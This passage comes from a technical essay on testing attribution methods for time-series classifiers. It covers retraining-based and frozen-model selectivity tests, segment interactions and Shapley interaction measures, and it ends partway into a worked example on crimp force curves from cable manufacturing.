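To fix this, they make the missing pixels hard to detect by setting each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. When neighbouring pixels are both missing, they solve the equations together. They then add a little noise. In a time series, the same idea produces the straight line that Huang and colleagues drew across a segment. For example, three missing points between the values 2 and 6 become 3, 4 and 5, plus noise.

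To test how well replaced pixels blended in, Rong and colleagues trained a small network to tell them from original ones. It made almost no mistakes when the replacement was a fixed value and many more when it was the noisy average. The same test would be worth running on time series, where a long straight line through a fluctuating signal is probably easy to spot.

They then ranked eight attribution methods in several ways and measured how well the rankings agreed. A rank correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means none:

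| Rankings compared | Fixed value | Noisy average |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, retrained models | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MoRF and LeRF, frozen model | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Frozen and retrained, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Frozen and retrained, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With the noisy average, frozen and retrained models gave such similar rankings that Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining. Their resulting test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), keeps the model frozen and uses a less conspicuous replacement.

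Two tests can agree because they share a bias, so their agreement doesn't show that either is right. When Song and colleagues repeated their experiment with ROAD, blurring the attributions improved the scores in 78 of 81 comparisons, slightly more often than with ROAR.

### Training the original model with noise

Another approach is to train the classifier on inputs with replaced segments before testing it. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023) did this when they introduced InterpretTime in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*. During training, they replaced a random share of each batch, from 0 to 80%, with standard noise in blocks of one to seven time steps. The test used the same noise, so the network had already learned to handle it.

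They trained three kinds of network on artificial data, heartbeats, and FordA, the engine-sensor dataset used in the earlier replacement experiments. By InterpretTime's area score, Shapley value sampling, which estimates Shapley values from randomly drawn orders, came first or joint first in eight of the nine combinations of network and dataset. For the transformer on FordA, it scored 0.650, compared with 0.248 for a random ranking. KernelSHAP scored below a random ranking in four of the nine combinations.

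Turbé and colleagues conclude that the falls "cannot be attributed" to a shift in distribution. That conclusion is too strong. They trained the network with noise in short blocks at random places, whereas an attribution may select one long run. Replacing a long run in an otherwise intact series may still produce an input unlike those the network was trained on.

But the noise training does seem to matter. Serramazza and colleagues left it out, which may explain why their scores with standard noise were nearly useless. On their ResNet, for example, Shapley value sampling scored 0.373 and a random ranking scored 0.371. On Turbé and colleagues' convolutional network, which was trained with noise, the corresponding scores were 0.757 and 0.312. The networks have different designs and the artificial data differ slightly, so the noise training may not explain all of the difference.

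Serramazza and colleagues nevertheless consider the special training a drawback, because it rules out classifiers that are already trained. A factory with a working crimp classifier would have to replace it with a specially trained one before testing the explanations.

### Fine-tuning a copy and limiting the damage

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, avoid this by adapting a copy of the existing classifier. They also limit how much of the input the test may remove:

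1. Copy the trained classifier and train the copy further on inputs with up to a share *β* of their values removed at random.
2. Take the *s* values that the attribution ranks highest in a test input.
3. Remove a random selection of them, normally a share *α*, but never more than *β* of the whole input.
4. Average the copy's accuracy over many random selections, and subtract it from the accuracy on intact inputs.
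5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the values outside the top *s*.

Suppose a series has 500 points, with *β* = 0.1 and *α* = 0.5. If the attribution marks 200 points, *α* would have half of them replaced, which is 100, but *β* limits the total to 50. The copy has therefore been trained on series with this many points replaced, but never with the points chosen by an attribution, so it can't have learned to infer the class from which points are missing. The same copy can also be used for every attribution method.

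The limit also helps in choosing how many points an explanation should mark. Suppose exactly 100 of the 500 points matter and the attribution ranks them first. If the test draws its 50 points from the top 100, all 50 matter. If it draws them from the top 200, only about 25 do, so the loss is smaller. Zheng and colleagues prove, under idealised assumptions, that the score rises until *s* reaches the size of the most important group and eventually falls. The peak can therefore indicate how many points to mark.

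To compare tests, they needed explanations whose correct order they knew. They took an explanation from integrated gradients and made five worse versions by adding more and more noise. A sound test should rank the six from least to most noisy. They tried this on recordings of human activity from 17 sensors and on data from boilers with mechanical faults. On the activity data, every test ranked the versions perfectly when they averaged its scores over all amounts of removal. The boiler data separated the tests. Here 1 means a perfect ranking:

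| Test | High-ranked points removed | Low-ranked points removed |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| ROAR | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| Random selection without fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.86 |

F-Fidelity clearly did best when low-ranked points were removed. But the selectivity test removes high-ranked points, and in that case the plain frozen model did almost as well as any remedy. The frozen model did worse on images. On one collection of photographs, both it and ROAR tended to rank noisier versions of a GradCAM explanation above cleaner ones, with correlations of −0.81 and −0.99 on the same scale, compared with 0.60 for F-Fidelity.

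The known order depends on the original explanation being good, because adding noise to a useless explanation can't make it worse. All six versions also come from one method, so the experiment shows that a test detects noise, but not that it can rank SHAP against GradCAM.

Researchers still treat the objection as unresolved. In *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), who include several of the F-Fidelity researchers, argue that existing explainers for time series often give the classifier unrealistic masked inputs. They train a generator to turn a masked series back into a realistic one while preserving the classifier's original prediction. Preserving the prediction suits an explainer, but a selectivity test that used the generator would tend to hide the losses it is meant to measure.

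### Reliance and information

Even if retraining completely solved the problem of unfamiliar inputs, it would change what the test measures. Suppose each series contains two identical segments, A and B, and either is enough to identify which of two equally common classes the series belongs to. The original model uses only A. Assume also that replacing a segment does nothing except remove its information, so a model that loses its evidence gives every series the same answer and is right half of the time.

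| Segments replaced | Accuracy of the frozen model | Accuracy of a retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A and B | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Without A, the frozen model can only guess, while a retrained model switches to B and loses no accuracy. The frozen result measures reliance, or what this particular model uses, while the retrained result measures the information still in the data. Retraining therefore gives the same curve of 1.00, 1.00 and 0.50 to an attribution that correctly ranks A first and to one that wrongly ranks B first.

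The operator of an installed classifier needs to know which segments the classifier relies on, but an engineer deciding whether a cheaper sensor could skip segment A needs to know what information that segment carries.

The example also weakens the case for retraining. Hooker and colleagues took the gap between 0.5% and 63.53% on ImageNet as a sign that unfamiliar inputs had caused much of the fall. But the table also shows a gap, though its inputs are familiar. A gap can arise because the original model relied on something a new model can do without.

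The same ambiguity affects the artificial data on which Hooker and colleagues validated ROAR. Each data point has 16 features:

**x** = **a***z*/10 + **d***η* + **ε**/10.

The class depends on whether *z* is positive. Only the first four entries of **a** are nonzero, so only the first four features contain *z*. The term **d***η* adds a shared disturbance to all 16 features, roughly ten times as large as the signal, and **ε** adds separate noise to each. Hooker and colleagues tested a ranking that put the 12 features without *z* first, which they call the worst possible. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly as they removed those features. With retraining, its accuracy held until they began removing the four informative ones. They conclude that testing without retraining had made a terrible ranking look good.

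The formula supports a different reading. The best linear weights are very nearly proportional to

**a** − **d**(**a**·**d**)/(**d**·**d**).

For a feature without *z*, the entry of **a** is zero but the second part generally isn't, so the model gives that feature a weight. It uses these 12 features to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the other four. When the tester removes the 12, the disturbance is no longer subtracted and overwhelms the signal. The frozen model did rely on these features, although none of them reveals the class by itself. The ranking is therefore the worst possible ordering by how much each feature reveals about the class, but not by how much the frozen model relies on it. A retrained model can cancel the disturbance by comparing the four informative features with one another, so it no longer needs the 12.

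### The dispute over retraining

Turbé and colleagues object that ROAR changes the distribution of the training data. Networks tend to behave alike if their training data come from the same distribution, but after this change the retrained network need not use the same time steps as the original. They conclude that ROAR describes the dataset, including how much of its information is redundant. *GANMEX* (2020), a study of explanations for image classifiers, had already described ROAR as more of an indicator of the dataset's key features.

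Hooker and colleagues had conceded that the two models differ, but they argued that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. In their view, if accuracy doesn't fall, the inputs were either useless or redundant, and testing several levels of removal should reveal redundancy as a sudden drop in accuracy.

The first half of this defence is sound if the retrained classifier is close to the best possible. If no classifier can match the original's accuracy without a certain group of segments, then the original must have used something in that group, though the argument doesn't identify which segment mattered. The second half is weaker. In the example with A and B, the sudden drop appears once both segments are gone, which happens at the same point for the correct ranking and the wrong one. A fall after retraining can therefore support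 an attribution, but the attribution may still be correct if there is no fall.

Noise during training can blur the same distinction. Suppose it hides A in 40% of the series and, independently, B in 40%. A model that reads only A would be right 80% of the time, while one that reads whichever segment is visible would be right 92% of the time. Training will therefore push the model towards using both, and replacing A alone will no longer lower its accuracy. That result is correct for the noise-trained model but misleading about a model trained without noise. F-Fidelity has a similar risk, since its fine-tuned copy may also learn to use B.

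### What each remedy costs

ROAR requires by far the most computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in all. On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues needed 3,903 seconds to evaluate one attribution method with ROAR and 33 seconds with ROAD. Time-series classifiers are often much smaller, and the crimping study was able to train 42 models.

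| Remedy | Extra computation | Model tested | What a fall in accuracy indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | New models for every attribution and level | Retrained models | The data have lost information about the class |
| ROAD | A quick infill for each input | The original | The original relied on the segment, if the infill goes unnoticed |
| Noise during training | Little, but only before the model is in use | The noise-trained model | That model relied on the segment |
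| F-Fidelity | One round of fine-tuning | The fine-tuned copy | The copy relied on the segment |

For a classifier already in use, only ROAD tests the model that makes the decisions, so the tester still has to rule out the unfamiliarity of the altered input as the cause of a fall in accuracy or confidence. One easy check is to replace the segment with the same stretch from another series of the same class, and then with that stretch from a series of the other class. Both swaps create similar joins and mismatches with the rest of the series, but only the second changes the evidence for the class. In the example with A and B, the frozen model's accuracy would stay at 1.00 after the first swap and fall to zero after the second. If a real classifier's confidence falls by about the same amount after both swaps, the unfamiliar input is probably the cause.

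## When segments interact

In the copied-segment example, the original model used only one of two identical segments. Other models use both, so the loss from replacing one segment depends on whether the other is still there. This violates the assumption that segments act separately and can make the test reject a correct attribution.

Let *D*(*S*) be the loss from replacing every segment in a set *S* at once, measured as the fall in accuracy or in the probability of the predicted class. For two segments A and B, the interaction excess is

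*E*(A, B) = *D*(A, B) − *D*(A) − *D*(B).

If the segments contribute separately, their joint loss is the sum of their separate losses and the excess is zero. A positive excess means that each segment can substitute for the other, so most of the harm comes only when both are replaced. A negative excess means that the model depends on having both, so once one is replaced, replacing the other does little further harm.

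Suppose half the series belong to class 1 and have a spike in each of segments A and B, while the other half belong to class 0 and have no spikes. One frozen model predicts class 1 if either spike is present. Another predicts class 1 only if both are present. Replacing a segment flattens its spike and has no other effect.

| Model | *D*(A) | *D*(B) | *D*(A, B) | *E*(A, B) | Shapley value of A and of B |
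|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either spike | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.25 |
| Both spikes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.25 |

No loss exceeds 0.50 because the models always classify the class 0 series correctly. The Shapley value of A is the average of the loss from replacing A first, *D*(A), and the additional loss from replacing it after B, *D*(A, B) − *D*(B). This average equals *D*(A) + *E*(A, B)/2, so each segment gets its own loss plus half of the excess.

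An attribution that gives A and B 0.25 each, and every other segment zero, is therefore correct for both models. If the tester replaces only the top-ranked segment, the both-spikes model's accuracy falls to 0.50 and the attribution passes, but the either-spike model's accuracy does not change and the attribution fails. The two models classify every intact series the same way, so the tester can distinguish them only by replacing segments.

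Retraining changes the excess too. In the copied-segment example it is zero for the frozen model and +0.50 for retrained ones.

The excess also depends on the scale of the output. Many classifiers add up evidence as log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and then convert the total to a probability *p*. Suppose the log-odds start at −2 and each of two segments adds 3. The probability is 0.98 with both segments, 0.73 with one and 0.12 with neither. Replacing one segment lowers the probability by 0.25 and replacing both lowers it by 0.86, an excess of +0.36, although the excess in log-odds is zero. Log-odds are better for finding out how the model combines evidence, while probabilities are better for finding out what would change its decision.

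### What happens to the curves

Each step of a cumulative curve shows how much replacing the next segment adds to the loss when the earlier ones have already been replaced. A segment's Shapley value averages this added loss over every possible order of replacement. A most-relevant-first curve follows only one order, out of 3,628,800 for ten segments.

When a ranking of ten segments puts A first, the either-spike model's accuracy stays at 1.00 until B is also replaced, because the model can still use B. Accuracy therefore falls at the second step if B is ranked second, but not until the tenth if B is ranked last. With the both-spikes model, accuracy falls at the first step wherever B is ranked, so the curve can't show whether the attribution identified B.

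When two segments back each other up, a worse ranking can also look better at the start of the test. Suppose a classifier's probability is 0.90. Replacing both A and B lowers it by 0.40, but replacing only one of them has no effect. Replacing a third segment, C, lowers it by 0.10 whether or not A and B are replaced. The Shapley values of A, B and C are 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10. Occlusion gives A and B zero and ranks C first, so the first replacement lowers the probability by 0.10 under the occlusion ranking and not at all under the Shapley ranking.

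| Order of replacement | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | Average height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (Shapley) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.675 |
| C, A, B (occlusion) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.725 |

The Shapley order does better than occlusion on average height, and its degradation score is +0.07 against −0.07 for occlusion. The decaying score of Šimić and colleagues reverses the ranking, with −0.01 for the Shapley order and +0.01 for occlusion, because it gives the first step three quarters of the weight. A score that gives early steps more weight penalises an attribution for finding backups.

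Some attribution methods fix an order themselves. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Predictions* (2021) introduced WinIT, which scores a time step as the effect of removing a window that starts at that step minus the effect of removing a window that starts one step later. If A comes just before B, A scores *D*(A, B) − *D*(B) and B scores *D*(B). For the either-spike model, A gets 0.50 and B gets 0. For the both-spikes model, A gets 0 and B gets 0.50. WinIT therefore detects a backup that single replacements miss, but it credits only one of the two segments.

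The tester can spot backups in a curve they have already computed by also replacing each segment alone and comparing that loss with the segment's step in the curve. This takes only one extra prediction per segment. If replacing a segment alone causes no loss, but replacing it at step seven causes a large fall, it probably had a backup among the first six segments replaced.

### Effects that cancel

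The effects of replacing segments can cancel out even when the segments don't interact. Suppose that replacing A lowers the probability by 0.30, replacing B raises it by 0.30, replacing either C or D lowers it by 0.05, and the effects add up. An attribution that ranks segments by absolute size puts A and B first, and replacing both leaves the probability unchanged. A bad attribution that puts C and D first looks better because replacing both lowers the probability by 0.10.

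The interaction excess of A and B is 0 − 0.30 + 0.30 = 0, which is correct. If the tester had recorded only the size of each change, the result would have been 0 − 0.30 − 0.30 = −0.60, and A and B would have seemed to depend on each other. The tester should therefore record the sign of each loss as well as its size.

Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, argue that cancellation has distorted comparisons between explanations of time series. Most tests replace all the top-ranked points at once, which favours methods whose top points all push the prediction the same way. They propose to replace the points one at a time and add up the changes:

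CPD = Σ ‖*F*(*x*ₖ) − *F*(*x*ₖ₊₁)‖₁, with *k* running from 0 to *K* − 1.

*x*ₖ is the series after removing the *k* points with the largest absolute scores, *F* is the list of class probabilities, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute changes over all classes. CPD stands for cumulative prediction difference, and higher is better. In the example with two classes, the good ranking scores 1.20 after two steps and the bad one scores 0.20. Cumulative prediction preservation is a companion measure that starts from the bottom of the ranking instead, and lower is better.

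They tried this on a recurrent network that predicts from hospital records whether a patient will die. Extrmask, one of the rivals, learns which points to hide:

| Attribution | Share of predictions unchanged after replacing 10% at once (lower is better) | CPD over 50 points (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, signed | 0.855 | 0.248 |
| Extrmask | 0.930 | 0.204 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 0.974 | 0.342 |
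| TIMING | 0.975 | 0.366 |

Signed integrated gradients changed the most predictions by far when the points were replaced together, but came behind the absolute version when they were replaced one by one. The two versions use the same scores and differ only in how they order the points. Jang and colleagues treat the first result as an artefact, which is fair if the aim is to find every point that affects the output. But an operator who wants to know what supported a prediction has good reason to rank by signed score, and the first test is more relevant for that purpose. CPD cannot check the signs, because reversing all of them would leave the absolute ranking and the CPD score unchanged.

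CPD also has a weakness. It counts every movement, so a classifier whose output fluctuates on unfamiliar inputs gets a high score whatever the ranking. The score also depends on the order of equally strong points. Suppose the log-odds are zero because two points add 3 each and two subtract 3 each. Removing the four alternately moves the class's probability back and forth between 0.50 and 0.05, for a total movement of 1.81. Removing the two positive points first and then the two negative ones gives only 1.00, because the probability is already close to zero before the second removal. Jang and colleagues warn that alternating the signs can inflate the measure, and ask testers not to use signs to arrange the points.

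TIMING, their own attribution method, is a version of integrated gradients that leaves random stretches of the series at their original values while it scales down the rest. Each point's score is then an average over many partly intact series, which should help with interactions. With zeros as the replacement value, TIMING had the highest CPD on all six real datasets they tested. The lead was large on boiler data (1.58 against 0.75 for ordinary integrated gradients) and on semiconductor data (0.67 against 0.50). On power readings from freezers, the scores were 0.409 and 0.405, with standard errors of about 0.11, so there is no evidence of a difference. Keeping whole stretches intact also helped less than TIMING's overall results suggest. On the hospital records, keeping single random points intact raised CPD from 0.342 to about 0.35, and keeping stretches intact raised it to 0.366, with standard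 errors of 0.02.

### Patterns spread over time

Some features of a series span more than one segment. For example, suppose a series rises steadily from 1 to 9 and is cut into three segments of three points. A classifier fits a straight line to the series and calls it "rising" if the slope exceeds a threshold. The fitted slope is 1. Replacing either end segment with the series mean lowers the slope to 0.52, replacing both ends lowers it to 0.03, and replacing just the middle segment lowers it to 0.97.

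If the threshold is 0.7, replacing either end changes the classifier's output, as in the both-spikes model. If the threshold is 0.3, one intact end is enough to preserve the output, as in the either-spike model. The excess of the two ends changes sign even though the classifier measures the slope the same way in both cases.

A delay between two peaks is harder to test. A classifier that measures the delay needs both peaks, so they have a negative excess. The flat stretch between them could reasonably appear in an explanation, since the classifier measures its length, but replacing it with another flat stretch changes nothing. The tester would have to move one of the peaks instead of replacing a segment.

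Frequency causes the opposite problem. If a classifier separates a fast vibration from a slow one, every segment shows the frequency, so any segment can substitute for another. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) points to evidence that scores for time points can fail in such cases. It computes integrated gradients for frequencies, or for trend and seasonal components, while the model still receives the ordinary series. A selectivity test of a frequency explanation would remove a frequency from the whole series.

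The excess needs to be calculated separately for each series because positive and negative values can offset each other in an average. Suppose a classifier raises an alarm if it finds at least three irregular beats, and count a cancelled alarm as a loss of 1. In a recording with exactly three irregular beats, replacing any one cancels the alarm, so each pair has an excess of −1. In a recording with four, replacing one has no effect but replacing two cancels the alarm, so each pair has an excess of +1. The average over the two recordings is zero, and a tester who looked only at that average would wrongly conclude that the beats act separately.

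In *CoLaX*, Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues (2026) test explanations on artificial series of this kind, in which the class depends on how many times a pattern occurs. Their method learns a summary of the whole series and uses it to decide which local patterns to treat as segments. It then computes Shapley values for those segments from the frozen classifier. When the patterns were no taller than the background, the method's agreement with their known positions was 0.933, where 1 is perfect. ShapeX, the pattern-matching method of Huang and colleagues, reached 0.641, and seven other methods scored between 0.17 and 0.48. Without the summary, CoLaX dropped to 0.290. When the patterns stood out from the background, removing the summary lowered the score only from 0.977 to 0.902.

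This is good evidence that context helps to locate repeated patterns, but the Shapley step can still miss a pattern that could substitute for another. Zhang and colleagues leave everything outside the chosen segments unchanged in every combination. If one of two interchangeable patterns is outside those segments, it is always present, so the other gets a score of zero.

### When one segment predicts another

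Neighbouring segments of a series usually resemble each other, so a tester can often predict a segment from the previous one. This property of the data, called autocorrelation, is easy to confuse with interaction, which is a property of the model.

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) gives a small example with forecasting models. The input has two values, and the later one depends on the earlier one with some noise (*x*₂ = *δx*₁ + *ε*). The model *f*₁ = *βx*₂ does not use *x*₁, while *f*₂ = *βx*₂ + *γx*₁ uses both values. The marginal influence of *x*₁ is the average amount by which knowing *x*₁ alone changes the expected output. For *f*₁, it equals |*βδ*| times the mean absolute deviation of *x*₁, which is above zero because *x*₁ predicts *x*₂. For *f*₂, the factor is |*βδ* + *γ*|. If *γ* = −2*βδ*, both models get the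 same score for *x*₁, although only *f*₂ uses it.

The paper's experiment doesn't support its conclusion that SHAP has this flaw in general. KernelSHAP correctly gave *x*₁ a score of 0.00 for *f*₁, which ignores *x*₁, and 0.42 for *f*₂. KernelSHAP normally fills in a missing input without regard to the others, so changing *x*₁ can't affect the output of a model that ignores it. The objection does hold for versions of SHAP that choose a value of *x*₂ to match *x*₁. ShapTime, another Shapley method for time series, gave *x*₁ a score of 1.27 for *f*₁.

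A selectivity test on a frozen model is safe for the same reason as KernelSHAP, as long as the replacement value doesn't depend on the neighbours, but a realistic infill does. Suppose *x*₁ has a standard deviation of 3, *δ* and *β* are 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Replacing *x*₂ with its overall mean typically changes the output of *f*₁ by 3.2. Replacing it with the best guess from *x*₁ changes the output by only 1.0, because the guess restores most of what was removed. When both inputs are replaced, there is nothing to guess from, and the change is 3.2 again. The two inputs therefore have an excess of +2.2, all of it produced by the infill, since the model ignores *x*₁.

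Methods that use realistic replacements showed the same loss of sensitivity in the experiment. WinIT and a related method, FIT, which draw missing values from a learned generator, gave *x*₁ a score of zero for both *f*₁ and *f*₂, even though it matters for *f*₂.

A third model shows a disagreement about what "using" an input means. Here the data follow *x*₂ = *δx*₁ exactly, and *f*₃ = *βx*₂ + *γ*(*x*₂ − *δx*₁). The bracket is zero for all real data, so *f*₃ gives the same forecasts as *f*₁. KernelSHAP and all four gradient methods nevertheless gave *x*₁ a nonzero score, and replacing *x*₁ would change the output. The paper counts the nonzero scores as errors, because it requires an explanation to depend only on a model's outputs for real data. It also requires a score of zero for any input that adds no information about the output once the other inputs are known. But in these data *x*₁ also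 determines *x*₂, so by that rule *x*₂ should score zero too, and the forecast would appear to depend on neither input. Single replacements fail in the same way in the either-spike model, where they credit neither of two interchangeable inputs.

### Finding interactions, and what it costs

The most direct method is to replace each pair of segments in turn. For *n* segments, this takes one prediction on the intact series, *n* on series with one segment replaced and *n*(*n* − 1)/2 on series with two replaced. For ten segments, the total is 56 predictions per series.

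Pairs can miss larger backups. If any one of three spikes is enough for the model, replacing one or two costs nothing and every pair has an excess of zero. The interaction appears only when the tester measures a pair after the third spike has gone. With a set *C* of other segments already replaced, the excess becomes

*E*(A, B | *C*) = *D*(*C*, A, B) − *D*(*C*, A) − *D*(*C*, B) + *D*(*C*).

*How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) averages each pair's interaction over two such contexts, one with the rest of the input intact and one with all of it replaced. In its experiments, adding the second context changed much of the list of strongest pairs, and adding more contexts changed it far less. Using both contexts roughly doubles the number of predictions, to 112 for ten segments, and would detect the interactions among the three spikes.

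Replacing all 2ⁿ subsets of n segments gives exact Shapley values and the excess of every pair in every context. The crimp curve has four phases and so only 16 subsets, few enough to find the interaction between phases 3 and 4 directly. If the tester retrains the model for each subset, even ten segments, with 1,024 subsets, require a lot of training.

A method that takes less computation is to draw random subsets, add up the attribution scores of the segments in each one, and correlate these sums with the measured losses. Over all four subsets of A and B, including the empty one, the correct scores of 0.25 and 0.25 have a correlation of 0.82 with the losses for both the either-spike model and the both-spikes model. Scores of 0.50 and zero reach only 0.58. Unlike replacing a single segment, this method gives the same results for both models and ranks the correct attribution higher. But even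 a correct attribution can't reach 1 if the segments interact, and the correlation doesn't identify which segments are responsible. When there are enough segments, the subsets should also all have the same size. If their sizes vary, almost any attribution with positive scores will do well, because larger subsets have both larger sums and larger losses.

The Shapley interaction index applies the idea of the Shapley value to pairs. It averages *E*(A, B | *C*) over all sets *C* of the other segments:

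*I*(A, B) = Σ [|*C*|! (*n* − |*C*| − 2)! / (*n* − 1)!] × *E*(A, B | *C*).

With only two segments, the index equals the ordinary excess. For the three spikes, it is 0.25 for each pair if replacing all three causes a loss of 0.50, because half of the weight falls on the case where the third spike has already been replaced. Readers have to check the sign, because the index is usually defined on the model's output with segments kept, rather than on the loss from replacing them. It is then negative for interchangeable segments and positive for segments that are needed together.

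| Method | Predictions for 10 segments | For 30 segments | What it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 56 | 466 | Pairs, with everything else intact |
| Every subset | 1,024 | 1.07 billion | All interactions |
| 100 random subsets | 101 | 101 | How well summed scores predict losses |
| Interaction index, 100 contexts per pair | 18,000 | 174,000 | Each pair's average over contexts |

The interaction index needs four predictions per pair of segments in each context, so with ten segments it takes less computation to run every subset and calculate the index exactly than to sample contexts. Sampling saves computation only when there are more segments.

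Interaction scores need checking, just as ordinary scores do. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) trained networks to perfect accuracy on strings from artificial grammars, where the researchers knew which symbols depended on each other. Only certain combinations of detection method and replacement value recovered the dependencies. Archipelago, the two-context method described above, consistently failed. Although those networks processed symbols rather than measurements, the result is a good reason to confirm a reported interaction by replacing the two segments separately and together.

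### Scoring segments as groups

An interaction also limits how well separate scores can describe a model. If A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the scores predict losses of *a*, *b* and *a* + *b* for *D*(A), *D*(B) and *D*(A, B). For any choice of scores, the absolute errors of these predictions add up to at least |*E*(A, B)|, because *E*(A, B) equals the third difference between loss and prediction minus the first two. The total error is therefore at least 0.50 for each of the two spike models. A single score of 0.50 for the pair, applied whenever either segment is missing, would describe the both-spikes model exactly.

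*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general result for functions whose terms multiply inputs together, so that a term counts only if all of its inputs are present. Separate scores for each input can't match such a function on every subset of inputs, but scores for the right groups of inputs can, with at most one group per term. In the paper's calculations, the smallest possible error of separate scores, summed over all subsets, grew roughly exponentially with the number of inputs. That growth rate comes from a curve fitted to computed values, and the number of subsets itself doubles with each added input.

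In GroupSegment-SHAP, Kim and Park group variables that depend on each other, then look for change points in each group separately. Each resulting block gets one Shapley value. Scoring every variable at every time step would require 220 to 12,000 Shapley values, depending on which of their four datasets is used, while scoring blocks requires 12 to 36 on average. The method draws random orderings of the blocks and makes about one prediction per block in each ordering. With 50 orderings, 24 blocks need 1,200 predictions, while the 672 individual input values they replace would need 33,600.

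On the transformer data this took 0.47 seconds per series, against 2.0 for TimeSHAP, which scores time steps. On electrocardiograms it took 2.4 seconds, against 0.25 for WindowSHAP, which uses fixed windows. The method had the best deletion score on all four datasets, for example 3.96 against 3.45 for the runner-up on recordings of human activity. Random groups did worse than no groups on every dataset, so having fewer units alone doesn't explain the gain.

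Kim and Park choose their groups by dependence in the data, which isn't the same as interaction in the model. Sensors that rise and fall together may contribute separately to the output, while independent sensors may matter only in combination, as when a classifier checks whether two readings have the same sign. Peaks in different time segments also stay in separate blocks, so a pattern defined by the delay between them is still split. In an artificial test, the overlap between the marked and the true regions was 0.45 when one block determined the output and 0.31 when two did so jointly. Kim and Park add that this test may favour their method because they built the true regions from the same kind of block.

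Huang and colleagues reduce computation in another way, by considering only combinations of segments that are directly or indirectly connected. They report that the computation per segment then grows in proportion to the number of segments. This assumes that segments influence each other mainly through their neighbours, which is doubtful for two distant peaks with nothing relevant between them.

A tester can also use the excess to form the groups, by merging any two segments whose excess is far from zero and repeating the selectivity test with the merged segment as one unit. In the either-spike model, replacing the merged segment causes a drop of 0.50 at the first step, and the correct attribution passes. The random control has to be as long as the merged segment. The tester should choose which segments to merge using one set of series and run the test on another, because a few of the 45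 pairs will show a large excess by chance.

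## A full example: crimp force curves in cable manufacturing

In their crimping study, Hofmann and colleagues trained a new classifier for every combination of replaced phases except the one that replaces all four. Because there are only four phases, the published accuracies are enough to calculate every interaction and Shapley value. Readers can also use the accuracies to check the study's conclusion that the test confirmed its explanations.

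### The curves and the classifier

Commercial crimp monitors compare each force curve with a reference and reject the joint if, for example, an area under the curve falls outside limits set by an expert. Hofmann and colleagues wanted a classifier that learns from the whole curve and names the fault. They recorded 1,617 curves on a semi-automatic press, 845 with a 16-strand wire and 772 with a thinner 12-strand wire. Of these joints, 805 were sound. For another 515, they had cut one to three strands off the wire before crimping. For the remaining 297, they had stripped too little insulation, so the press crimped some of it along with the copper.

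They kept the 500 points of each recording during which the tool touches the terminal, rescaled the forces to a fixed range, and set aside 324 curves for testing. Their classifier was a random forest of 150 decision trees. Each tree classifies a curve through up to 20 successive comparisons, such as whether the force at point 210 exceeds a threshold, and the forest averages the trees' results. The forest classified 311 of the 324 test curves correctly, which the study reports as an accuracy of 0.959. It rejected six sound joints, passed four faulty ones, and assigned the wrong fault to three others.

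### What SHAP highlighted

The researchers computed a SHAP value for each of the 500 points and averaged the values within each phase. The table shows the means over the test curves of each faulty class. The totals are the averages multiplied by the number of points.

| Phase | Points | Missing strands: average | Total | Crimped insulation: average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, settling | 75 | 0.00083 | 0.062 | 0.00040 | 0.030 |
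| 2, rolling in | 75 | 0.00196 | 0.147 | 0.00090 | 0.068 |
| 3, compression | 195 | 0.00168 | 0.327 | 0.00271 | 0.528 |
| 4, springback | 155 | 0.00027 | 0.042 | 0.00042 | 0.065 |

Hofmann and colleagues concluded from the averages that phase 3 is very informative for both faults, that phase 2 contributes strongly when one or two strands are missing, and that phase 4 is irrelevant. For missing strands, phase 2 has the highest average, but phase 3 has the highest total, more than twice that of phase 2. For crimped insulation, phase 4 has almost the same total as phase 2, although they describe phase 2 as supportive and phase 4 as insignificant. The operator's display chooses its colours from the averages, rescaled within each curve, so it can't show how far the top phase leads.

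The study also splits the missing-strand results by the number of strands removed. The average for phase 3 rises from 0.0012 with one missing strand to 0.0029 with two and 0.0030 with three. The researchers take this as a sign that the forest relies more on compression as the fault gets worse, but the thickness of the wire may explain part of the rise. *A Dataset of Univariate Crimp Force Curves for Data-Driven Time Series Analysis* (Hofmann, Bründl and Franke, 2025) reports that all 51 joints with three missing strands used the thicker wire, compared with 76 of the 172 joints with one.

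The figures for two missing strands also seem to contain an error, because they add up to 1.004 over all 500 points. A forest's SHAP values normally add up to the probability it gives a class minus the average probability of that class, and this difference can't exceed 1.

### Forty-two retrained forests

If the attributions were right, the researchers reasoned, replacing phase 3 should clearly lower accuracy and replacing phase 4 should hardly matter. There are 14 ways to replace one, two or three of the four phases. For each one they tried three replacements: zero, a random value, and removing the columns altogether. They trained a forest on each of the 42 altered datasets under the same conditions as the original and measured its accuracy on test curves altered in the same way. Zero and the random value gave the same accuracy every time, so they share a column here:

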